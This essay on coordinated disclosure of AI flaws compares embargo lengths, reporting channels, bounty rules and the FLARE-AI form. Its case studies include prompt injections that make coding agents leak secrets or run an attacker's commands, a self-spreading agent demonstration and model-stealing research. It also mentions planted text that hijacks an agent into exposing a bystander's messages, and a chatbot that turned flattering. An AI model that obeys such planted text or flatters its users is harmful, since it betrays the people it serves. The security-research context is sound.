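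An outsider can't always tell whether a quick remedy exists. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days, after users complained that the model had become too flattering. OpenAI could act quickly because it only had to restore the previous version. Private notice might have had the same effect, but the public complaints were fast and also warned other users.

There is still a case for giving a developer about a week's notice before publishing a study of flattery. The developer might show that the sample was unrepresentative or that the testers used an old version, and a week gives it little chance to suppress the result. Other behavioural flaws need a longer wait before publication. For example, Transluce's category also includes the sexual grooming of minors, where details could help an abuser.

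When volunteers set disclosure dates case by case, developers don't know how much notice they will get, and volunteers can be accused of choosing a date to embarrass the company. Volunteers can reduce that suspicion by writing down their reasons before they contact the company.

### The pressure on embargoes

Some security researchers now think a 90-day disclosure window is far too long, because AI tools help other people find the same flaws. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, told an online shop in April 2026 about a flaw that let customers complete purchases without paying. He was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. Since ten others had already reported the flaw, more people had probably found it and not told the shop.

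Anand also asked a language model to help him identify the flaw fixed by the published security patches for React, a widely used tool for building websites. He had a working attack in 30 minutes. This used to take experienced specialists days, which gave users some time to install a patch.

His third example is a failed embargo on a Linux flaw. In spring 2026 Hyunwoo Kim agreed with Linux distributions, which package the system for users, to keep a vulnerability called Dirty Frag secret for five days while they prepared patches. Within hours, other people who had independently found the same type of flaw published it. No distribution had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours. Those who published may not have broken a promise, because an embargo binds only the people who agree to it.

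Anand picked these three striking cases to make a point, and they don't show how often people now find the same flaw independently. A flaw that lets people shop for free is also easier to find by accident than most. But the argument for shorter embargoes requires only a moderate rise in duplicate discoveries, and these cases make that rise believable.

Coordinated disclosure assumes a lone finder, which has never fitted jailbreaks very well because so many people look for them and post them online. One advantage of hosted AI products over ordinary software is that the developer can change the product for everyone at once, without giving attackers a patch to reverse-engineer.

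Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws that the company finds in open-source projects and in closed software it has permission to test. Anthropic is shortening its 90-day disclosure deadline for reports made from 1 January 2027. It aims to publish those after 30 days if the flaw is critical or high in severity and after 45 days otherwise, or as soon as a patch is out.

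| Situation | Anthropic's target from January 2027 |
|---|---|
| Critical or high severity | 30 days |
| Any other severity | 45 days |
| Maintainer making progress near the deadline | Possible extension of 14 days |
| Criminals already exploiting the flaw | 7 days, with a possible extension of 7 |
| No reply from the maintainer | Escalation to an outside coordinator after 15 days |
| Patch available | Full technical details generally 30 days later |

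These deadlines generally don't apply to flaws that outsiders report to Anthropic, which has a separate policy for such reports. A volunteer could still cite the deadlines in negotiations. Anthropic would find it awkward to argue that 90 days is too short for its own engineers when it gives an unpaid maintainer 30, though it could fairly reply that retraining a model takes longer than correcting a line of code.

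### Why maintainers want more time

Many maintainers of open-source projects are volunteers with other jobs. According to The Decoder, several asked Anthropic to slow down its disclosures. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 findings, and maintainers had patched 97. By 2 November, on Anthropic's own count, it had reported 5,087 findings to 680 projects and knew of 629 patches. Between those dates, it reported about 21 findings a day, while maintainers patched about three.

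Those figures don't mean that maintainers miss most deadlines. Many reports were recent, and 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside firm's check, so some may be false alarms. Anthropic may also not know about every fix. Even so, repairs are falling behind discoveries. A shorter deadline doesn't give maintainers more time to write patches, and hurried patches can introduce new bugs.

Publishing an unrepaired flaw helps users only if they can act on it, such as by switching off a feature. Otherwise it mostly helps attackers who hadn't found the flaw. The case for a short deadline is therefore strongest when others have probably found the flaw and users can protect themselves without a patch. A general 30-day deadline barely reflects either condition, although Anthropic allows itself to adjust its dates.

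Anthropic's main answer to maintainers is to limit how fast it sends reports. It promises to try to agree on a pace with a project before sending it large numbers of findings, and to include a suggested patch where it can. This is probably easier on maintainers than sending a hundred reports at once with a longer deadline. But it also delays some reports, and people who use the affected software get no protection from a finding until it is reported. In November, about 4,100 findings that outside firms had confirmed as real had not yet gone to maintainers, though some duplicated earlier reports.

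Finders may also not follow the disclosure deadlines they publish. VulnCheck, a security company, pointed out in June 2026 that ten findings had passed Anthropic's 90-day limit without being published. There may have been good reasons for the delay, but a deadline puts less pressure on vendors if the finder often lets it pass.

### A deadline for the five volunteers

In the invented case, planted text makes the agent treat a stranger as its owner. Part of this flaw may have an ordinary fix. The software around the model can check a user's account number before carrying out an order, so identifying the owner no longer depends on the model. If the agent runs on a public framework, the framework's maintainers could make this repair, and the volunteers should report the flaw to them as well as to the three developers.

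A single 60-day limit for all four recipients would be reasonable. They should all get the report on the same day, with the same publication date and a list of who else has received it. The report should give the number of attempts the volunteers made on each model and how many succeeded, but leave out the bystander's messages. If a recipient hasn't replied after 15 days, the group could ask a coordinator to contact them.

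One developer may ask for more time while another has already added a filter. The volunteers should agree only if the developer says what it will do with the extra days, and they should first consult the other recipients, whose users are also waiting. If someone else publishes the flaw, the volunteers should immediately tell all four recipients and publish advice on protecting an agent, even if nobody has finished a repair.

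The volunteers can also protect their claim to the discovery during the embargo by posting a cryptographic hash of their report on the first day, which they could do for free. A hash is a short code calculated from the report's text, and it reveals practically nothing about the contents. Anthropic publishes one for each finding. When the details come out, anyone can recalculate the hash to check that the text hasn't changed. The volunteers would then have less reason to rush to publish if a rival claimed the flaw.

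## Where does a report go, and what happens to it?

Developers don't normally share reports of AI flaws with each other, so who hears about a report depends largely on where the finder sends it. She can send it to the developers, to a coordinator (which may look for other affected vendors), to a public database (which keeps a record), or to a company that pays for it.

### The main recipients

A developer may have several channels for reports. OpenAI has one form for objectionable content and another, run by the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, for security vulnerabilities. Anthropic takes vulnerability reports through HackerOne, and Google has its own reward programme. Whoever first receives a report has to triage it by trying to reproduce the flaw, checking whether the programme covers it and looking for earlier reports of the same flaw, and engineers normally see only the reports that pass.

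CERT/CC receives reports through an online platform called VINCE. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that specialists review each report and, if they think it is warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and with companies that build the model into their own products. They can also issue CVE identifiers and publish vulnerability notes. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, also has a form, but it is mainly for organisations reporting security incidents, especially in government and critical infrastructure, so volunteers with a newly discovered flaw will rarely need it.

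Sending a report to a database doesn't get the flaw repaired. The AI Incident Database (AIID) collects incidents that have appeared in the news. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes it as an index of harms and near harms, including both AI systems' errors and people's misuse of them. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) catalogues failures and vulnerabilities that people submit. Both are public, so a finder shouldn't send either one an unrepaired flaw during an embargo.

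Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, runs 0DIN, a bounty programme for flaws in any company's AI systems. Unlike a broker such as Crowdfense, 0DIN coordinates with the affected vendors. It may pay for a flaw that the developer's own bounty excludes. Before selling a report, a finder should still ask who else will see it and when she may publish.

The field counts in the table come from the FLARE-AI survey by Longpre and colleagues.

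| Recipient | Required fields | Accepts anonymous reports | What it can do with a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Bugcrowd) | 4 | No | Repair its own systems and pay a reward |
| Anthropic (HackerOne) | 5 | Yes | Repair its own systems |
| Google | 8 or 9 | No | Repair its own systems and pay a reward |
| CERT/CC | 13 | Yes | Contact all affected vendors and publish a notice |
| CISA | 18 to 20 | No | Coordinate the government's response |
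| 0DIN | 9 | No | Pay the finder and contact vendors |
| AVID | 6 | No | Add a public record |
| AIID | 7 | Yes | Add a public record |

### Five problems with the existing forms

The survey covered 12 reporting systems. Three allowed anonymous reports, nine had a route to public disclosure, and eight had a process for coordinating with other bodies. Longpre and colleagues also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including developers, coordinators, universities and bounty platforms, between June and August 2025.

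The figure for coordination makes the practice look better than it is, because the survey gave credit for having a process without measuring how often anyone used it. The eight include the vulnerability forms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, yet the survey found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors.

Longpre and colleagues identified five problems:

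1. *Finders don't know where to go.* Many of the AI researchers they spoke to were unaware of OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels, and fewer still knew about CERT/CC or CISA.
2. *Each system covers different things.* One takes only vulnerabilities and another only incidents. They also sort harms into incompatible categories, so nobody can easily combine their records.
3. *Forms ask for too much or too little.* The form that MITRE, a US non-profit, provides for attacks on AI systems has 53 fields, while OpenAI's Bugcrowd form has seven. Developers want to know the model's version, the product through which the finder reached it and her location, but most forms ask only for the model's name.
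4. *Reports don't travel.* A finder has to enter much the same information on every form. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the flaw is already public, although recipients need to know this to decide what to handle first.
5. *Hardly any form gives guidance on illegal material.* For some images, merely possessing the evidence may be a crime.

The survey was written by the team that built FLARE-AI to solve these problems, and some of its members work for organisations that receive reports, including CERT/CC and Google. Anyone can check the survey's counts of form fields against the forms. Its claim that researchers don't know the channels is less well supported, because it is based on conversations with people the team chose to consult. The survey describes the forms as they stood between July 2025 and January 2026, and OpenAI has since opened a new programme.

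### What bounties exclude

OpenAI's security bounty rewarded 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. OpenAI then added a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that pose a real risk of abuse but don't count as security vulnerabilities. The new programme covers harmful actions by agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways around its account restrictions (OpenAI, 2026). The first category includes prompt injection that hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful, provided the hijacking works at least 50 percent of the time.

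OpenAI treats general jailbreaks as out of scope, such as those that make a model use rude language or repeat information anyone could find with a search engine. It may make an exception for other flaws that lead directly to user harm, if they have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A careful study of flattery would probably earn nothing under this rule, since flattery may have no discrete fix.

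These limits have practical advantages. People can reword a jailbreak endlessly, and a company that paid for each version would spend a lot of money without making its model much safer. The 50 percent rule lets staff confirm an attack in a few tries. But it is a poor measure of danger, because a criminal can easily send seven emails, and an attack that works one time in ten has about a 52 percent chance of succeeding at least once in seven tries (1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52).

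Chance also matters near the threshold. If a flaw works exactly half the time, a finder who tries it 40 times has about a 44 percent chance of seeing fewer than 20 successes. Someone who gets 19 should probably run more trials before deciding that the flaw doesn't qualify.

OpenAI pays for some jailbreaks, but in private. In July 2026 it made a temporary bounty on biological risks permanent and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement.

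Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* has similar rules. Researchers apply for an invitation and must sign a non-disclosure agreement to join. They may say publicly that the programme exists and that they take part in it. Anthropic runs a separate bounty for conventional vulnerabilities, which pays nothing if a report isn't detailed enough for staff to reproduce the problem.

People without an invitation have had one other way to tell Anthropic about a dangerous jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), in May 2025 the company was accepting reports of universal jailbreaks found on public forums, if they drew out information about biological threats. A volunteer who saw one on social media could report it without testing anything.

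According to the FLARE-AI survey, Google distinguishes four kinds of prompt attack and accepts three of them in its reward programme. Reports of content that breaks Google's rules go through separate channels. The survey found that Google's programme has a route to public disclosure, as do OpenAI's and Anthropic's vulnerability programmes. OpenAI's announcement of its Safety Bug Bounty doesn't mention a non-disclosure agreement, but participants would need to check the full terms on Bugcrowd to be sure.

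OpenAI and Anthropic apply their strictest secrecy to the most powerful jailbreaks. Keeping these from the public is reasonable, because a working method for getting biological weapons advice could help a murderer. Secrecy is harder to defend if it stops someone who finds a jailbreak from warning another developer whose model has the same weakness. A confidentiality agreement can also divide a volunteer group, since the member who signs it may no longer be free to discuss her results with the others. Before signing, she should ask whether the agreement covers flaws the group found earlier and whether she may notify other affected companies.

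### One report for many recipients

FLARE-AI, short for Flaw Reporting for AI, is a free, open-source form for flaws in any general-purpose AI system. It begins with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intentions use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

The first two answers determine which of the form's four report types applies. If harm has occurred, the report describes a security incident when an attacker could exploit the flaw and a real-world incident otherwise. If nobody has been harmed yet, it describes a vulnerability when an attacker could exploit the flaw and a hazard otherwise. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice without any prompting, but hasn't hurt anyone, would be a hazard.

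The form then shows only the questions that fit the case. Six fields are compulsory, and a finder can complete up to 30. The core of a report covers the reporter's identity, the system, the type of flaw, what happened, the date and the likely kinds of impact. Contact details are optional.

During the consultations, finders wanted a short form and recipients wanted a detailed one, and the extra optional fields are a compromise. The designers also renamed a field called "policy violations" to "potential policy violations", because the original name sounded like a confession by the reporter. They separated a flaw's severity for an individual from its severity for society, which suits a flaw like flattery that may do one person little harm but affects millions.

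When the finder finishes, FLARE-AI produces a file that other organisations' software can read and suggests recipients based on her answers. She can change the selection, or download the file without sending it to anyone. Under the design, developers would receive the full technical details, while incident databases would receive only the public information.

If the answer to the third question is yes, the form doesn't accept the report and directs the person to an authority, such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the US or the Internet Watch Foundation in the UK. Possessing such material is a crime in many places whatever the reason, so a researcher who saves an image as evidence may commit an offence. Attaching the image to a report could also spread it further. Of the 12 systems in the survey, only AIID gave guidance about this on its form, though Google refers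 researchers to a separate page for illegal content.

Some child-safety experts had suggested a second track, in which the authority would get the evidence and FLARE-AI would get a short report that named the model but included no prompts or images. The paper describes a stricter design that blocks these reports completely. That is safer for everyone who handles reports, but the developer has to learn about the flaw some other way. Volunteers shouldn't test for this kind of output at all. If a model produces it unexpectedly, they should stop, avoid copying or forwarding it, and ask the authority what to do.

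FLARE-AI is available, but only parts of it worked when it launched on 1 July 2026. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, call it a demo and explain that it delivers reports to only a few organisations that have agreed to receive them. For other organisations, it produces the file and a list of suggested recipients. Carnegie Mellon University says FLARE-AI connects to VINCE, among other systems. A finder can use FLARE-AI to write a report, but she should check that each developer has received it.

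Nobody has measured whether the tool leads people to report more flaws, and its designers leave this to future research. There seem to be no published figures on how many reports it has handled. The evidence so far comes from sessions in which security researchers used early versions to report flaws they had already found. The sessions uncovered confusing terms and missing options, which the team corrected. But every participant had agreed to file a report, so the sessions can't show whether someone who now posts jailbreaks on social media would file one.

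### A coordination centre and the objections to it

FLARE-AI grew out of a broader proposal by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They called for standard flaw reports with agreed rules for researchers, disclosure programmes with a wide scope and legal protection, and shared infrastructure to distribute reports to everyone a flaw might affect. Longpre and Appel describe a Disclosure Coordination Center for distributing the reports.

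The FLARE-AI form sends the finder's report to the recipients she selects. A centre's staff could also test other models for the same weakness, arrange a common publication date and follow up with a developer that doesn't reply. Lauren McIlvenny, who works on threat analysis at Carnegie Mellon and advised the FLARE-AI team, makes a similar case for CERT/CC, pointing out that a person who finds a problem in one system usually isn't looking at other vendors whose systems might share it.

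Finders sometimes get flaws fixed without a centre. *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, WIRED, 2026) reports that the company LayerX found a way to trick several AI web browsers, including OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, into ignoring their safeguards. LayerX says the companies responsible have fixed the problem. But vendors may recognise LayerX's name, and a group of five hobbyists might not get the same response.

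The most immediate objection is the work of handling reports. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the company Humane Intelligence, thinks FLARE-AI could be useful but told Knight that reporting schemes have to cope with a flood of issues, many of them trivial. Apple has already had this problem with ordinary software. According to The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported*, people sent Apple masses of AI-written reports about vulnerabilities that didn't exist, so it limited how many reports each researcher could submit and imposed a 30-day waiting period. The limit then stopped Bynario, an Italian start-up, from reporting a serious flaw in macOS. Apple later contacted the company. Bynario estimated that the flaw was worth $100,000 to $200,000 on the black market.

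A tool that sends one report to a dozen organisations saves the finder time, but if the report is wrong, staff at each organisation may spend an hour finding that out. A centre could reject such a report once on behalf of all of them, which is a good argument for having people as well as software between finders and organisations. Security researchers also suggested to the FLARE-AI team that software could group similar reports, so that 50 rewordings of one jailbreak would count as a single case.

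Somebody would have to pay those people. Volunteers have little money to contribute. Developers would benefit most and can easily afford it, but a centre that depended on their money might hesitate to publish a flaw against their wishes. Public money would avoid this conflict, though it would leave the centre exposed to changes in government policy.

Chowdhury's other concern was whether credible and authoritative organisations would stand behind a reporting scheme. Developers would have to trust a centre that also works with their rivals, and finders would have to trust it not to reveal their names. On 18 June, three members of the US House of Representatives introduced the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), which might provide some official backing. The bill directs NIST, the US standards agency, to set up a voluntary programme and a national database of AI flaws in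 consultation with CISA, according to the House Science Committee's summary. The committee's amended text would let NIST build the system itself or have outside organisations do it, and would also let it adapt an existing database.

Knight reports that members of the FLARE-AI group were consulted on the House bill, so its similarity to their ideas isn't independent support for those ideas. In the Senate, Mark Warner has proposed the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, which also aims to improve tracking of AI security and safety incidents. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation presented SAFE, an industry platform through which companies can learn from each other's incidents and near misses, as Antipov (2026) reports in *Linux Foundation представила SAFE* ("The Linux Foundation has presented SAFE"). If these systems don't exchange reports, finders will only have more forms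 to fill in.

The third objection is that a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract criminals and spies. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge the danger and say that FLARE-AI doesn't keep reports centrally. But their paper also describes functions that would let recipients retrieve reports and export them in bulk, and it is hard to see how these could work unless someone stores the reports. Every recipient also keeps its own copy, so a report sent to twelve organisations could be stolen from any of them.

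CERT/CC has held unpublished software vulnerabilities for decades, so the risk of a leak isn't new. But the risk lasts longer with AI models, because a flaw with no complete repair may remain useful to attackers after the case is closed. A centre could reduce the risk by first sending most recipients a short warning, then sending the method only to those whose products are affected. This would slow repairs a little, but the delay seems justified for a universal jailbreak.

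### Four forms or one for the five volunteers

Suppose the three developers in the invented case are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. To report the flaw to all three and to CERT/CC, the volunteers have to complete 30 or 31 required fields (4 for OpenAI, 5 for Anthropic, 8 or 9 for Google and 13 for CERT/CC), compared with 6 for FLARE-AI.

The volunteers would save less time than the difference suggests. Six fields are unlikely to hold everything a developer needs to reproduce the flaw, so they would have to complete some optional ones or answer questions later. They can also paste one good description into all four forms. But the saving grows with the number of recipients. Zhu and colleagues estimate that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

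The volunteers may not qualify for a reward from OpenAI. The company's rule on hijacked agents mentions its browser, ChatGPT Agent and similar products, but the volunteers built their own agent using OpenAI's model. If the planted text worked in 12 of 40 attempts, its 30 percent success rate would also fall well short of the 50 percent threshold. They should still report the problem, because OpenAI can use the information to protect its customers.

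It makes sense for the group to involve CERT/CC on the first day, rather than wait until a developer fails to reply, because the flaw affects models from all three companies and may affect others that the volunteers never tried. For the maintainers of the agent framework, an email will probably be enough.

The person who opened the three accounts may prefer to remain anonymous, since a developer could ban her for the tests. Anthropic and CERT/CC accept anonymous reports, and CERT/CC could approach the other two companies without giving her name. But a developer that stores its customers' conversations can still find her account by searching for the planted text. Including a session number would help engineers find the right conversation, but it would also identify her account immediately.

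The volunteers also have to be careful with FLARE-AI's first question. The agent posted a bystander's private messages, so the flaw has already caused harm. The form will therefore classify their report as an incident and may suggest sending it to public databases. They should leave those databases off the list of recipients until the embargo ends.

For now, the volunteers should probably write the report in FLARE-AI, download it and use the text to file directly with each recipient. They should keep every case number and reply. If a company closes the case because the flaw is outside its bounty program, they should ask whether it plans to fix the flaw anyway, since the product may be unsafe even if the company won't pay for the report.

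## When should findings be published, and in how much detail?

After reporting a flaw, a finder still has to decide when to tell the public and how much to reveal. These are separate decisions. Users can often protect themselves if they know which product is affected and what the flaw can do, while an attacker needs a working method. The finder can therefore publish a warning first and the method weeks later, or never publish the method.

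### Where findings appear

Many jailbreaks appear first on social media, and Longpre and colleagues consider some of the posts irresponsible. A screenshot is also weak evidence, because it is easy to fake and doesn't show how many attempts failed before one worked.

| Outlet | Credit | Checking by others | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate social media post | Instant, but easily lost or disputed | Anyone can try the attack until the developer blocks it | Criminals learn of the flaw as soon as the developer does |
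| Blog post after a fix | A clear date and author, sometimes with the vendor's thanks | Readers can compare the vendor's account, but may be unable to repeat the attack | Good, if the fix works and users have it |
| Preprint | A dated paper that others can cite | Anyone may check it, but nobody has to | Depends on whether the authors told the developer first |
| Conference paper | The most valuable kind for an academic career | A few experts read it before publication | The delay usually leaves time for a repair |
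| Private report, never published | Perhaps a payment, but no public record | Only the developer can check it | Attackers learn nothing from the finder, and neither do users or other developers |

Vendors sometimes prefer to keep findings private. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that the three companies rewarded people for finding flaws in their agents without telling the public about the flaws. Confidentiality terms in a private bounty can also prevent findings from being published.

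A preprint is a paper that researchers post online before a journal or conference has reviewed it. Preprint servers normally keep every version, whereas a blogger can change a post without leaving a trace. Readers can see, for example, that Shapira and colleagues revised their description of the set-up in *Agents of Chaos*.

Peer reviewers mostly judge whether the methods support the conclusions. They rarely repeat an experiment, although some security conferences have a separate committee that runs the authors' code. By the time of review, an experiment on a hosted model may be impossible to repeat because the developer has replaced the model or blocked the attack. Volunteers who want others to check their work should therefore arrange this before the developer fixes the flaw, for example by asking an outsider to run the test during the embargo.

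### The Month of AI Bugs

In August 2025, Johann Rehberger published a post about security flaws in AI products almost every day. Rehberger, a security tester who had set up several teams to simulate attacks, did much of the project on evenings and weekends. *Wrap Up*, on his blog Embrace The Red, lists 29 posts and names 15 products, including ChatGPT, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Google's Jules and Amazon Q Developer. Most are coding agents, which write and run software for a programmer. The typical attack was a prompt injection that made the agent leak secrets or run an attacker's commands.

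In his announcement, *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (Embrace The Red, 2025), Rehberger wrote that he had reported flaws to the vendor of every coding agent he reviewed. Some vendors fixed them within days, others ignored the reports for months, and a few stopped answering. The dates below come from his posts and from *Agentic ProbLLMs* (Rehberger, 2025), the slides for a talk he gave that December.

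| Product | Reported | What the vendor did before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 26 May 2025 | Fixed the flaw by 6 June |
| Amazon Q Developer | 5 July 2025 | Fixed the flaw on 17 July |
| Devin | 6 April 2025 | Acknowledged the report, then didn't answer questions about a fix |
| Windsurf | 30 May 2025 | Acknowledged the report, then didn't answer further questions |

Publication was useful even where the vendor had acted. Amazon didn't issue a security advisory until 7 October, 82 days after it fixed the problem, but Rehberger had already told customers about it in his August posts.

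Embrace The Red gave two reasons for publishing flaws that vendors hadn't fixed. *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means* explains that more than 120 days had passed without a fix and that users needed the information to protect themselves. The project *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025) also aimed to draw attention to unresponsive vendors to encourage them to act.

The first reason is stronger when users can do something about the flaw. Devin's customers could restrict the agent's internet access, and Windsurf's could press their account managers for a fix or stop using the product on untrusted code. But the posts also reached people who might want to attack those customers. Rehberger tried to limit that risk in Embrace The Red's *Hijacking Windsurf*. He described the weakness and showed a demonstration, but blacked out the planted text because the flaw had not been fixed.

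The redaction probably protected Windsurf's users less than it appeared to. Rehberger told his audience in December that the same planted text often works on several agents, and he had published working text for other products. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025), a commentary written halfway through the month, reproduced some of it. A competent attacker could have adapted one of those examples, but the redaction may still have been worthwhile because someone with less skill might have given up.

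Willison noticed that fixing most of the unrepaired flaws would have made the product much less useful. An agent that can't visit unfamiliar websites is safer, but few programmers would choose it. A longer embargo might not have led to repairs for flaws like these, because the vendor had already decided to accept the risk. Anthropic had closed an earlier report from Rehberger about a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, saying that its documentation already warned of the danger.

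The last post demonstrated AgentHopper, a program that combined several of the flaws to spread from one programmer's agent to another's through shared code. Rehberger made it ask for approval before spreading and restricted which machines could download it. This was the riskiest part of the series, since a self-spreading program can do far more harm than any one of the flaws. But the demonstration also showed vendors why they shouldn't judge each flaw on its own.

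The series brought Rehberger plenty of credit. *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), the written version of the research, lists six conferences where he presented it. But other people had found some of the same flaws. Willison mentions an independent report of the flaw in Anthropic's file-access software, and Rehberger thanked two people who had also reported the GitHub Copilot flaw to Microsoft.

### The browser bugs of July 2006

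Rehberger's format dates from July 2006, when H.D. Moore, who created the attack-testing software Metasploit, published a browser flaw every day. Schneier's *A Month of Browser Bugs* (2006) counted 31 flaws, 25 of them in Microsoft's Internet Explorer. Moore had used five fuzzers to find hundreds of flaws and had warned browser makers that attackers could do the same. He went public because he thought the companies were responding too slowly, according to The Register's *Daily flaws ratchet up debate* (2006).

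Microsoft repeated its usual position that finders should report flaws directly to the vendor. It added that many of Moore's examples only crashed the browser and that it had already fixed the more serious ones. Moore's best evidence in reply was an email from a Russian who had been exploiting one of the flaws and complained that Moore had exposed it. If criminals already use a flaw, publishing it gives defenders information that some attackers have anyway.

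Moore held back detail throughout the series. He chose examples that demonstrated a weakness without giving attackers a direct way to run their own code, and Microsoft had seen the bugs in advance, according to CIO's *After feud, researcher promises daily browser bugs*. Rehberger varied the detail from post to post. That made his work more useful to people who wanted to test their own agents, but each post required a separate judgement about misuse.

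Schneier thought Moore could have continued indefinitely. Schneier had some sympathy for the security researcher Eric Rescorla's argument that finding more holes hardly improves software that still has many left. The argument applies even more strongly to prompt injection, which has no complete fix. Still, several of Rehberger's reports led vendors to close specific routes by which planted text could do damage, and those fixes don't depend on how the attack is worded.

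### Two academic studies that held something back

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that an odd, repetitive request could make ChatGPT stop behaving like an assistant and produce passages it had memorised in training. The team spent about $200 on queries and extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages, some with people's contact details. They compared the output with a large collection of web text to confirm that the passages weren't made up.

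The researchers discovered the flaw on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later. They included the full method in the paper but blacked out personal details in the examples. They also warned that blocking this request wouldn't stop the model from memorising its training data. Within days of publication, journalists found that ChatGPT refused such requests and warned users that they might be breaking its terms. That made the published method less useful to attackers and to anyone who wanted to repeat the experiment.

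The second team withheld more. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used ordinary paid queries to work out the final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. They got OpenAI's approval before extracting the layers, confirmed the results with the company and then deleted the data. They also notified every service they knew to be vulnerable. By the time they published on 11 March 2024, OpenAI and Google had changed their products to make the attack harder.

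For the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo, the team worked out a basic measurement of the model's internal size but, at OpenAI's request, didn't publish it. They didn't attempt to extract that model's final layer. Three days later, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) published their own estimate of the measurement, about 4,096, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. Withholding the number kept it out of public view for less than a week, and was much less worthwhile than waiting for the companies to change their products.

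OpenAI's confirmation also gave readers evidence the team could not have supplied alone. Volunteers can ask developers for similar confirmation, and a developer that won't repair a flaw may still be willing to state that it reproduced the result.

### Cursor and the seven-month wait

Notifying a developer can still go badly, as it did in a 2026 case. Mindgard, which tests the security of AI systems, found that the Windows version of the AI coding tool Cursor would run a malicious program planted in a project folder as soon as someone opened the folder. This was an ordinary software bug, so a specific fix was possible.

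According to *Cursor 0day*, Mindgard reported a bug in Cursor on 15 December 2025 and heard nothing for a month. Cursor's head of security then blamed a failed automatic process and invited Mindgard to a private bounty programme. The report was closed there as out of scope, then reopened after HackerOne reproduced the bug. Mindgard repeatedly asked for updates through the spring. On 1 June it told HackerOne that it intended to publish, and on 14 July, 211 days after its first report, it released the full details.

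Cursor's *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026) defended the decision to treat the bug as out of scope, arguing that customers choose which projects to open and can switch on a restricted mode for folders they don't trust. Cursor admitted failing to keep Mindgard informed. An August update described a fix and told users to install version 3.13.25 or later.

The dates don't establish that publication forced the repair. In *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*, a user of Cursor's forum cites press reports that Cursor dealt with the problem on 13 July, the day before Mindgard's post. If that date is right, the threat of publication may have helped, but the post itself came too late to have caused the repair. Publication did lead to a public record of the bug in a Spanish catalogue, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-63093* (2026), dated 17 July.

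Mindgard sells security testing and benefits from the attention, but its timeline suggests it had good reason to lose patience. The bug was also too simple for redaction to help much, because anyone who understood the description could exploit it. Mindgard included temporary protections for users, which are more important when describing a flaw reveals how to exploit it.

Cursor handled another report much better. It worked with researchers at the security company Novee on a different flaw and fixed it in February 2026. The researchers published the details on 28 April, as reported in Hackread's *Cursor AI IDE Vulnerability Allows Code Execution Via Hidden Git Hooks*.

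### Does publication speed up repairs?

The best-known evidence comes from ordinary software. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that collected vulnerability reports. They estimated that disclosure made vendors 137 percent more likely to release a patch at any given time. For example, if a secret flaw had a 1 percent chance of being patched on a given day, a public one would have about a 2.4 percent chance. Immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days.

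The 2010 journal version gives much the same increase in likelihood but puts the time saved at about 35 days. Both versions found that vendors patched severe flaws sooner and responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC hadn't handled. This gives some support to using a coordinator, although CERT/CC may simply have taken on the flaws that vendors considered most urgent.

Flaws weren't randomly assigned to be published or kept secret, so the estimate of how disclosure affects patching depends on how well the statistics adjust for other differences between the two groups. The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a blogger's reanalysis, shows how difficult that adjustment is. In the raw data, from 2001 to 2003, public flaws went unpatched for longer than undisclosed ones. The blogger suggests that finders reported the worst flaws privately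 and that vendors fixed those first.

After adjusting for severity and other factors, the blogger concluded that patches took about 35 percent longer after private disclosure. This looks like a misreading. The model estimates how quickly patches arrive, so a ratio of 1.35 for private disclosure should mean faster patches. Severe flaws and open-source products also have ratios above 1, and Arora and colleagues found that vendors patched both sooner. Unless the blogger labelled the variable backwards, the result contradicts the conclusion. The model also fits the data poorly, so neither side of the debate should rely on it.

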